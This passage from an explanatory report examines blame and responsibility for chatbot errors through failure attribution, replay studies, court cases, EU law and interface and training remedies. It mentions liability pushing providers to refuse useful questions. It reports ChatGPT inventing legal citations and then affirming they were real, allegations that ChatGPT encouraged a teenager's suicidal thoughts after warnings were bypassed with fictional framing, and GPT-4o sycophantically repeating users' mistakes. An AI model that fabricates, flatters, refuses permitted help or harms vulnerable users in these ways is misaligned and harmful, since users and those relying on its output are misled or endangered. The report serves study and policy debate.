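Conversations between a person and a chatbot are in some ways harder to judge than the tasks in the agent test, which all definitely failed and each have one official mistake. A chat may not have failed at all, and if it did, part of what went wrong may have been in the user's thinking.

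The rule of naming the earliest mistake also works badly for chats, because the user writes first. If the man with the sore calf doesn't mention his operation, that omission comes before anything the chatbot does wrong. The rule would therefore tend to blame the user, as looking only at the last step does, even when the chatbot could easily have prevented the harm.

A company may analyze chatbot failures without considering user error as a possible cause. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service chatbot for food delivery at the Chinese company Meituan. An outside language model inspects the chatbot's live conversations and attributes each confirmed failure either to the chatbot's model or to another component, such as its written procedures, its tools or the surrounding software. Staff repair the other components. For a model error, the system cuts the conversation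 off at the first wrong decision, constructs a better one and uses it to train the model.

Over five rounds of this, the share of bad cases fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. Customer satisfaction, which doesn't depend on the inspecting model's opinion, started 4.6 percentage points below that of the GPT-5.4 system being replaced and rose to about the same level. The attributions were evidently useful as a whole, though this doesn't show that each one was correct. Jiang and colleagues don't list the customer as a possible source of failure. That makes sense for a company that can repair its software but can't retrain its customers, but it also means we can't tell from the system's records how many failures began with an unclear request.

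### Changing one thing and running it again

Someone reading a transcript has to guess what would have happened if the user or the model had acted differently. Researchers can observe part of this with *controlled replay*. They return to a point in the conversation, change one thing, let the model continue, and compare the result with unchanged reruns, which show how much the answers vary by chance.

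For the man with the sore calf, researchers might test three versions of his message, running each 20 times: the original, one that mentions the operation and the swelling, and the original with an instruction to ask about symptoms first. Suppose the chatbot tells him to see a doctor in one run of the first version and 19 of the second, and asks about swelling or surgery in 17 runs of the third (these numbers are invented). The researchers would then know that his omission changed the advice, and that the developer could usually have got the chatbot to ask for the missing facts.

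Researchers used replay this way when they blanked out the model's earlier replies in the divided tasks. Replay is stronger evidence than a label because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about which mistake was decisive. Someone still has to judge whether the new answer is better, which is easy for a sum and harder for advice about a sore leg.

Replay also stops being reliable once the user would have to respond to something new. If the chatbot asks about swelling, the transcript doesn't show what the man would have said, and simulated users have so far been a poor guide to real ones. Replay can't show whether he would have followed better advice, either.

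Researchers could fill some of these gaps with interviews like those with MEDLINE users. With permission, they could contact a sample of users soon after their conversations and ask what they had wanted to know, what they had left out and what they did next. For a health question, a clinician would have to ask about particular symptoms, since the man would be no more likely to mention the swelling to a researcher than to the chatbot. The researchers could then add the missing facts to the original message and send it to the chatbot again.

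## Who is blamed for a wrong answer, and who should answer for it?

Researchers could establish much of what caused the failure by interviewing the man with the sore calf and replaying his conversation, but they would still have to decide whom to hold responsible. Most people assign blame after hearing only a short account of what happened.

### Whom people blame

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about invented accidents in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a person or a machine. When the main driver was steering safely and the second driver wrongly took over, participants put more blame on the second driver, who had made the only mistake, whether that driver was a person or a machine. In other stories,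 both drivers made a mistake: the main driver steered towards the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in. When one of them was a person and the other a machine, participants blamed the machine less.

A user who accepts a chatbot's wrong answer is much like a second driver who fails to step in. If people judge the two cases alike, they will tend to blame the user. But a driver can see the pedestrian, while a chatbot user often has no sign that anything is wrong, and people may take this difference into account.

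Studies with mock jurors suggest that doctors run a legal risk when they disagree with an AI. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose choice of treatment had harmed a patient. If the AI had recommended standard care, participants were more lenient towards a doctor who accepted the advice than towards one who rejected it. If the AI had recommended something unusual, they were not similarly lenient towards a doctor who rejected it. Bernstein and colleagues' *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025) found that mock jurors were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if an AI had detected it than if the AI had missed it too. Doctors who fear being sued might decide it is safer to agree with the AI, which would encourage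 overreliance.

People can also misjudge which of their own decisions went wrong, especially when the consequences appear late. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people each played six rounds of a simulated naval battle. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence, and another how many for attack. The timing of the defence mattered most. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived.

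After a bad round, many players left their defence unchanged and attacked later, although the timing of attacks affected the score less than the defence did. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players often blamed the wrong decisions and the wrong adviser. However, they inferred this from what players changed, and they also suggest that players may have delayed their attacks to keep aircraft in reserve because they thought their defence was too weak. If so, the players had found roughly the right problem but chosen a poor remedy. Someone who learns weeks later that a chatbot's advice was wrong may find it at least as hard to work out what to do differently, because they may have consulted several other sources by then.

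These experiments measure how people assign blame, but deciding who deserves it takes a further argument. Awad and colleagues worry that juries would be too lenient on faulty machines, so they suggest that legislators set the safety standards for shared-control cars. This assumes that a mistake by a machine or its maker deserves more blame than participants gave it, which is reasonable, but the experiment can't test it.

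### Lawyers who file invented cases

Invented legal precedents are the kind of wrong answer courts have dealt with most. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger sued an airline over an injury. One of his lawyers used ChatGPT for research, and it made up several court decisions. When the lawyer asked whether one of them was real, ChatGPT replied that it was. A colleague signed the brief without checking the cases. When neither the airline nor the court could find them, the lawyers submitted text that they said came from the decisions, but ChatGPT had written that too.

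Inventing a precedent is a model error by any standard, but this did not excuse the lawyers. Under US federal court rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it. Judge P. Kevin Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but he held that lawyers have a "gatekeeping role" and must make sure their filings are accurate. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The fine depended heavily on what the lawyers did after others questioned the cases, and Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem early.

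The fine did not end the practice. By 2026, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than a thousand decisions around the world involving invented citations or similar AI errors, many of which were made by people without a lawyer. Some judges have turned to harsher penalties. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama decided that fines were not deterring lawyers. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case. Two of them had not used ChatGPT themselves, but their names were on the filings.

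These courts had to decide only whether the lawyers had met their duties, and OpenAI was not a party to either case. A sanction against a lawyer therefore doesn't imply that the model's provider did nothing wrong.

### An airline and its chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) held the airline responsible for a wrong answer from the chatbot on its website. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to a page on the same website that said the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

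Air Canada argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt, and that he could have found the correct policy by following the link. The tribunal took the first argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, and that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was right and another wrong. It ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation.

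Moffatt could have avoided his loss with one click, and the New York lawyers could have avoided their fine by looking up the cases, yet Moffatt won. The decisions are consistent because both held responsible the party that had presented the AI's output to others as reliable. The lawyers did so by signing the brief, and the airline by putting a chatbot on its website. The airline case carries limited weight, however, because a small tribunal's decision does not bind other courts and Air Canada gave little evidence about how the chatbot worked.

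### When the provider pleads misuse

Responsibility is harder to assign when a person uses a general chatbot directly, with no lawyer or airline in between. *Raine v. OpenAI* is the best-known dispute of this kind. It is mainly about whether ChatGPT responded safely to a boy in distress, and only partly about information, but OpenAI's defence relies on the user's conduct more openly than most defences do.

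Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. According to Fortune (2025), they also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put continued engagement before his safety. One of their legal theories is *strict product liability*, which does not require proof that the company was careless. They argue that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026).

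OpenAI denies that it caused the teenager's death. In a court filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that he had shown significant risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also says that he got around the chatbot's warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as developing a fictional character. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI adds that the complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that needed more context.

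OpenAI also pleaded that any harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" (quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). Here *misuse* means use outside the permitted purpose. OpenAI pointed out that its terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm and told users not to rely on its output as their only source of factual information. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing". In a statement quoted by PC Gamer, he said that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else", including Adam.

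In California, a company could not defeat a claim just by showing that the user broke its terms of use. Under the state's standard jury instructions, misuse defeats a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it, and the jury should therefore regard it as the only cause of the harm. A company that trains its chatbot to recognise people at risk of suicide will find it hard to argue that it could not foresee such users. User fault that falls short of that test can still reduce the damages. The jury then assigns each party a percentage of the responsibility, but the law gives no formula for doing so.

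The family's theory also depends on whether ChatGPT is a product. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a software-based service. Strict liability generally covers products, so if the court agrees with OpenAI, the plaintiffs would have to rely on other claims, such as negligence.

There appears to be no verdict yet, and the litigation could last for years. *Raine* is among the cases listed in the coordination order for the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which brings similar suits before one judge in San Francisco. The first order covered twelve cases (National Law Review). By July 2026 there were about two dozen, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August the judge was still approving the plaintiffs'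 legal team (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

Newer suits against OpenAI more directly concern wrong information. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that the chatbot designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive. If these cases go to trial, the courts may have to examine what each user told the chatbot, what it should have asked, and whether following its answer was reasonable.

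State governments have found a way to sue AI companies that depends less on what any user did. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general brought separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI in October 2026. They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, and also of falsely presenting ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". They cite harms including dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. If they can prove this, OpenAI will have trouble relying on terms that tell users not to trust the answers too much.

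### What European law requires

Two main EU laws bear on this question. One requires human oversight to prevent errors, and the other sets out who pays when a defective product causes harm.

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or people's creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

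Requiring overseers to be aware of the risk may not be enough. The students in the flight simulator knew that their aid made mistakes, and still followed most of its wrong instructions. But Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, so a regulator could reasonably ask a provider to plant errors and show that overseers catch them.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. That year, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Even after those dates, Article 14 would not help someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about a sore calf, because such a chatbot will usually not count as high-risk.

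The new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product even if people use it over the internet, which rules out the argument OpenAI is making in California. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts can presume some of this if the case is too technically complex or the company withholds evidence. The directive covers only certain kinds of damage, such as property damage and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), so Moffatt's lost refund would not qualify.

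A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, taking into account its reasonably foreseeable use. According to the directive's preamble, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the mistakes of someone who isn't concentrating or the foreseeable behaviour of children. However, a court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault. The preamble's example is someone who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the damage. The man with the sore calf didn't mention his operation because he had no idea it was relevant, so it would be hard to call him negligent.

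He would first have to show a court that wrong advice can be a product defect. According to the preamble, information is not a product, and the rules should not apply to the content of digital files, such as e-books. The EU's Court of Justice had reached a similar conclusion under the old directive in *VI v. KRONE-Verlag* (2021). A newspaper column recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was not part of the physical paper's characteristics.

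A provider could argue that a chatbot's answer is information, just as the column was. The injured person could reply that a newspaper only carries advice written by someone else, while a chatbot produces its own, so a tendency to give dangerous advice is a fault in how the software works. This reply is stronger if the complaint is about the design, for instance that the chatbot gives treatment advice without asking about warning signs, than if the complaint is only that one sentence was false. The directive's text does not settle the question, so courts will have to decide it.

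### Use error in medical devices

Medical-device makers use an international standard, IEC 62366-1, whose definition of error goes further in protecting users. It defines a *use error* as something the user does or fails to do that leads to a different result from the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. A poor match between the device and its users, the task or the surroundings can cause such an error. A result caused by a device malfunction doesn't count as a use error.

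The standard separates use error from *abnormal use*. Use counts as abnormal only if the user deliberately went against the normal use of the device and the manufacturer had no further reasonable way to reduce the risk through interface design. A company therefore can't dismiss an accident as abnormal use merely because the user ignored the instructions.

Manufacturers have to predict use errors, reduce the risks and then test the device with people like its future users. If a tester makes a dangerous mistake, the manufacturer looks at what led to it and whether a design change would help. It should first try to make the design safe, then add protective features such as alarms, and turn to warnings and training only for the risks that remain.

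If the man's chatbot were a medical device for laypeople, his failure to mention his operation would be a use error that its maker should have expected. An on-screen warning that the chatbot can make mistakes would be the weakest response. General-purpose chatbots mostly fall outside medical device rules because whether software is a medical device depends largely on the purpose its maker declares. ChatGPT Health and similar services make the distinction between general-purpose chatbots and medical devices harder to defend.

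### Who ought to carry the duty?

*Mata* rests on the view that professionals must verify whatever they sign. Clients and courts rely on a lawyer's signature because a trained person takes responsibility for it, and they would have little reason to rely on it if the lawyer could blame a machine. The American Bar Association takes a flexible version of this view in *Formal Opinion 512* (2024), under which how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task.

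Critics can reply that careful professionals also miss errors, as the mammography studies found, and that thorough checking may take as long as doing the work without AI. This objection is weak for an invented court case, which a lawyer can discover in a minute by looking it up, but stronger for a radiologist who reads hundreds of images a week and would have to examine each one as though the AI had not flagged anything. A duty to verify is fair only if the professional has the time and evidence to do it. It also does not help laypeople, who do not sign anything and may not know how to check.

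Economists of law often start from prevention. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi argued that the law should aim to minimise the total cost of accidents and of avoiding them, which often means placing the cost on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose that people ask a chatbot 50 million health questions a year. If each user spends a minute checking the answer, they will spend about 830,000 hours, worth over €16 million at €20 an hour. If the provider could prevent the same harm for €2 million by having the chatbot ask about warning signs, it should bear the cost. (These numbers are invented.)

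This argument usually favours making the provider pay, but the party who can avoid an error most cheaply differs from one error to the next, and sometimes the best result requires care from both sides. A user whose losses are always covered has less reason to read a warning, which is one reason the law reduces damages for a victim's own fault. Liability can also lead a provider to refuse useful questions, leaving people without good answers they would have received. Others object that the party who can prevent a harm most cheaply may have done nothing wrong. Calabresi's approach allows for this because it is meant to reduce costs, not to identify wrongdoers.

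*Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) describes how people can be blamed for failures they had little control over. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and its makers. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected when the speed sensors iced up, and the pilots, who had little recent practice flying by hand, suddenly had to do so in confusing conditions.

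US accident investigators and prosecutors treated Uber's role differently after one of its self-driving test cars hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. The investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber for assessing risk poorly and doing too little to stop its drivers from becoming complacent. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

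However, that driver could have watched the road, and a defender of the prosecution would say that this was the whole job. Elish's idea describes misplaced blame only where the person's control really was limited, and she doesn't say how limited it must be. The lawyers in *Mata* had all the control they needed, while a nurse who must accept or reject an AI's warning every two minutes, without time to read the patient's notes, has much less.

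Ben Green makes a related argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that requiring oversight makes a flawed system look safe enough to use and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the overseer. Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan before the agency adopts it.

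Supporters of oversight can answer that people sometimes correct a machine well, as clinicians did in three of the seven medical data sets that Campagner and colleagues examined. People denied a benefit by an algorithm also need someone with the power to reverse the decision. Green's proposal leaves room for both, since he objects to relying on oversight that nobody has tested. His evidence concerns governments, which can hold a public review before they buy a system. It is less clear who would review a chatbot that millions of people have already chosen for themselves.

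### Reviewing a failure without looking for a culprit

Hospitals have long held *morbidity and mortality conferences*, where staff review cases that ended badly and try to learn from them without blaming anyone. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same for clinical AI. Staff would report an error or near miss and preserve the prompt, the output, the model version and what the clinician did next. A panel with clinical, technical and safety expertise would then reconstruct the event.

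The panel would use what Mui and colleagues call *tool-in-loop attribution*. It would follow the risk from the patient's circumstances and the information given to the AI, through the output and how the screen presented it, to the clinician's interpretation, the action taken and the effect on the patient. It would also ask why existing checks did not catch the problem. Finally, it would classify the event under four headings. In one of their examples, a doctor asks an AI about renewing a new patient's prescription for methotrexate, a drug for arthritis that can be fatal if a patient takes it every day instead of once a week:

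| | The methotrexate case |
|---|---|
| **Trigger** (what exposed the weakness) | Old records omit how often to take the drug, and the patient's bottle says daily |
| **Mechanism** (how the risk arose) | The AI accepts the bottle's instruction and misses a well-known danger |
| **Clinical pathway** (the effect on care) | It recommends a dangerous prescription, which the doctor might accept |
| **Corrective action** (the remedy) | An automatic check on how often patients take the drug, a step to verify their medicines, and a pharmacist's review |

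The doctor's request was incomplete because the records were incomplete, but the researchers had instructed the AI to name any missing information that affected its recommendation. The AI did not, so this counts as a model error even though a bad label and poor records came first. The remedy includes changes to both the workflow and the software, and a named person would be responsible for each change. Mui and colleagues describe the process as one that avoids blame but still holds people accountable.

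Two clinicians classified five such cases and agreed on all 20 classifications. Their initials match those of Sanjay Basu and Paulius Mui, two of the paper's authors, so they already knew the scheme well, and other reviewers might agree less often. The cases were also made up, and each one ends before a clinician accepts or rejects the AI's advice, so the reviewers never had to decide how much of a failure came from the tool and how much from its user. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the method on new events in working hospitals.

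In the US, some records of these reviews could receive legal protection as patient-safety material, which would encourage staff to be candid. That protection could also make the panel's findings harder for an injured patient to use in court, so hospitals would still need a separate way to decide on compensation. The proposal covers only AI that clinicians and care teams use, so no panel would review the case of a patient who asks a chatbot at home.

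## Should effort go into better models, better interfaces or better-trained users?

Knowing who was responsible for one failure doesn't settle how to prevent the next. Developers can change the model, designers can change the interface, and teachers can train users. The most useful evidence comes from experiments that change one of these and measure how well people and the model perform together, but such experiments are scarce. Many studies test a remedy on simulated users, ask people only whether they liked it, or give one group both a lesson and a chatbot, so nobody can tell which of the two helped.

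### Models that ask

The case for working on the model is that one change reaches every user, including those who don't know what they have left out. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to ask about missing details before it wrote a description for an image generator. They define what a question is worth as follows:

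Value of a question = expected result after hearing the answer − expected result without asking

If someone wants a picture of a family at breakfast for a furniture catalogue, asking about the table is more useful than asking about the food. To train Qwen, the researchers took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and had another model play a user who knew the missing details. They rewarded Qwen for the share of those details it recovered. When Qwen could ask one question per missing detail, training raised that share from 28% to 78%. Training made no difference when Qwen couldn't ask any questions, so the improvement came from asking better questions rather than from guessing better.

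The researchers then tested it on 76 people. Each person tried to reproduce six pictures, three with the trained model and three with the untrained one, and could stop answering questions at any time. The conversation brought their images closer to the target with both models, but about twice as much with the trained one. People using the trained model answered 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9 and finished in 7.3 minutes instead of 8.9, although the questions and answers together contained 37% more words.

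This is strong evidence that training can improve a model's questions. But both versions had to keep asking until the person stopped, so the experiment compared good questions with poor ones and didn't test whether asking is better than not asking. In tests with simulated users, trained models that could choose when to stop tended to stop too early, and the share of missing details they recovered fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. The participants also had the target picture in front of them, while the man with the sore calf would have had to know whether his leg was swollen.

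There is less evidence for information tasks. *Beyond Passive Critical Thinking* (2025) trained models to ask for facts missing from maths problems, but tested them with another model as the user. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) had people rate a coding assistant's questions, but not the resulting code. In the Fitbit symptom study, chatbots that drew out more information were more accurate, but the study didn't measure what users concluded.

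*Towards Better Health Conversations* weakens the objection that people dislike having to answer questions. Its participants each discussed a health question of their own with an ordinary version of Google's Gemini and with a version trained to ask for context. They found the second more helpful and more efficient. The second version also had a side panel that showed the best answer so far while the questions continued in the main column. The ordinary version had no such panel, so the layout may have contributed to the result.

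### Models that express doubt

A model could also flag answers that are more likely to be wrong. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers that came with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", though the effect depended on the wording. However, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, reports that showing the AI's uncertainty had no effect, and that several other measures either had no effect or did harm. Such phrases can help people choose between answers only if they appear more often with wrong answers than with right ones.

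Ranking the suggestions helps when the first one is right, but may make matters worse when it is wrong. A ranking might have helped the Oxford participants, who often saw a right condition and a wrong one without knowing which to choose. But the radiologists who saw five ranked diagnoses were the most likely to repeat the model's wrong first choice.

### Would a stronger model make all this unnecessary?

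Some people expect better models to solve the problem without any of these measures. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) offers evidence on this from a 2024 study in which 1,501 Americans judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. Participants could search the web and saw GPT-4o's estimate of the chance that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates to match how often such statements were true.

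From the results, they worked out how accurate people are at each level of the AI's confidence. In an update from August 2026, they used this to predict what would happen with the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol:

| | Model alone | People decide every case, with the model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 73.3% | 74.1% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search** | 86.4% | 83.0% |

Switching from GPT-4o to Sol would raise people's accuracy by almost nine points, more than any interface change or user training tested on this task. The model's own accuracy rises by 13 points. With GPT-4o, people's involvement improves accuracy slightly, but with Sol it lowers accuracy by more than three points, so users' own decisions become a larger source of error.

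The prediction assumes that people would respond to Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's, but they might trust a newer model more. Sol is probably also better than its score suggests, because 12 of the 20 apparent mistakes the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the data.

Fact-checking also favours the argument for stronger models because the model receives the complete statement. About two-thirds of Sol's improvement would reach the user. In ChatBench, where people had to write their own questions to the chatbot, well under half of GPT-4o's lead over Llama reached users. A more knowledgeable model does little for someone whose message leaves out the main symptom. Stronger models will remove the need to choose between models, interfaces and training only if they also get better at finding out what the user has left out.

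### Interfaces that slow people down

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a screen so that people have to think before they can accept an answer. The idea came from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). In the three designs they tested, people had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did.

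*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. This matters for a commercial chatbot because its users can switch to a less demanding one.

Later tests have been mixed. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The designs failed especially with people who don't much enjoy thinking hard, who might seem to need them most. Most of the evidence for forcing also comes from single decisions rather than long conversations.

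Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's can even do harm when the AI is the better judge. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on older diagnostic software whose suggestions clearly helped doctors who had not yet formed a hypothesis but barely helped those who had. In Everett and colleagues' small trial, clinicians who answered first did slightly worse than those who saw the AI's opinion from the start.

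When people share their first answer with a chatbot, its advice can also get worse. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, had 60 people rank items by their usefulness for survival, discuss the ranking with GPT-4o, and then submit a final version. People who started with worse rankings got worse advice, and the more of their mistakes the chatbot repeated, the worse their final rankings were. A designer who wants people to think first should therefore have them write their answer where the chatbot can't read it.

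### Warnings, links and forms

A rare warning can change what people do, but they soon stop noticing one that appears under every answer. The strongest example is a hospital trial described in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. An AI system read patients' heart traces and alerted the doctor when it predicted a high risk of death. Among 15,965 patients, 3.6% of those in the alert group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the others, or about one death fewer for every 140 patients. The reduction occurred mainly among patients the system had classified as high-risk.

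Those alerts were about the patient, though, while a chatbot would need to warn people about its own answers. A registered trial, *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*, would be a closer test. It is designed to enrol about 50 doctors and test whether brief prompts help them reject wrong suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1.

Links to sources help people check an answer only if they follow them, and Jake Moffatt did not follow the link the airline's chatbot gave him. *AI Watchdog* reports that, across five experiments with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. If the same holds for links, a link to the exact sentence that supports a claim should help far more than a link to a forty-page report.

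Designers can also replace some of the free conversation with a fixed structure. A form could ask everyone with a sore calf about swelling, warmth and recent surgery, whatever they typed first. Forms work best when someone can list the important facts in advance, which is possible for calf pain but not for most things people ask a chatbot. For longer tasks, Shao and colleagues recommend showing the model's intermediate steps so that people can catch errors early. One experiment in *AI Watchdog*'s review supports this. People were better at checking and steering a data analysis when the system divided it into goals and assumptions they could edit.

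A simple display can work as well as a detailed one. In a second fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, with 2,000 people, participants were right 68.9% of the time without AI and 72.3% when they saw its exact estimate. They did just as well (72.5%) when the system showed only three levels, roughly "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true". Their main problem was overconfidence in their own judgement. The researchers estimate that correcting this would add 1.7 percentage points, while correcting how participants weighed the AI's estimate would add 0.1. A display might therefore help more by showing people their own record than by adding detail about the AI's.

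### Can training change how people use AI?

The best argument for training is that people take it with them to every chatbot they use. Two trials with doctors seem to support training. In Goh and colleagues' trial, doctors gained almost nothing from GPT-4. In a later trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, every doctor first had 20 hours of training. According to LUMS, the Lahore university behind the trial, those who then used GPT-4o scored 71%, compared with 43% for those with conventional online resources.

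The second trial doesn't show that training caused the difference between the two trials, because everyone in it had the training. The 28 points are the effect of access to GPT-4o among trained doctors in Pakistan, who also worked with different resources from the American doctors in the first trial. The same amount of training did not protect the doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* from errors planted in GPT-4o's output.

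Other medical studies also can't separate the effect of training from the effect of having the AI tool. In *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence*, 326 doctors raised their scores from 57% to 78% after a 90-minute course, but they could use GPT-4 only in the second test. *Enhancing pediatric asthma management in underdeveloped regions through ChatGPT training for doctors* randomly assigned doctors to either five minutes of training plus access to ChatGPT or a lesson in searching the literature.

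Two randomised experiments come closer to isolating the effect of a lesson. Koyuturk and colleagues showed all 60 participants a video on AI, including its tendency to agree with the user. Half then learned general rules for writing prompts, and half learned to keep their assumptions out of the prompt and to ask for criticism and evidence. Afterwards, the chatbot was much less likely to copy the second group's wrong items into the same positions in its ranking. But it repeated their mistakes about as often overall as it did the first group's, and their final rankings were no more accurate. Because everyone watched the video, the experiment can't show whether it helped both groups.

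Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, randomly assigned 274 people to watch a video on the history of AI or play a game in which they acted as a language model in training. Each person then dealt with a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, asked for money for no good reason, or promoted a particular hotel. The chatbot's odds of success were 42% lower among people who had played the game, with an uncertainty range of 4% to 65%.

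This shows that a short lesson can change behaviour, but not that it improves judgement. Success rates fell for both the charity and the dishonest request, which looks more like general wariness than skill at telling them apart. Wariness would do little for a person whose main problem is discrimination loss. Fan and colleagues did find that, among people who paid, those who had played the game gave more to the charity and less to the dishonest chatbot, but few people paid the dishonest chatbot at all.

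Most studies also end too early to show whether a lesson lasts. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) tested pupils two days after a school workshop, and assigned them by class rather than individually. Even immediate results can mislead. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025), trainees did better in quizzes after each unit, but not in a broader test of what they understood about AI.

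### Practice with the right answers

A lecture may be the wrong kind of training, because people usually learn whom to trust by seeing who turns out to be right. In a reanalysis first published in December 2025, Berger and colleagues examined whether such feedback makes a difference, using the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' review. The typical study gave participants 30 tasks in one session without practice, and only ten studies included conditions with feedback.

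The results are on the same scale as the original review's, so a positive number means complementarity. The brackets give the range of plausible values:

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **All experiments** | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to +0.34) |
| **Experiments in which the AI explained its answers** | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to +0.48) |

Feedback seems to matter most when the AI also explains its answers. This makes sense because an explanation shows what the AI relied on, and the right answer shows whether that was a good basis. After enough cases, a person may notice which kinds of explanation go with mistakes.

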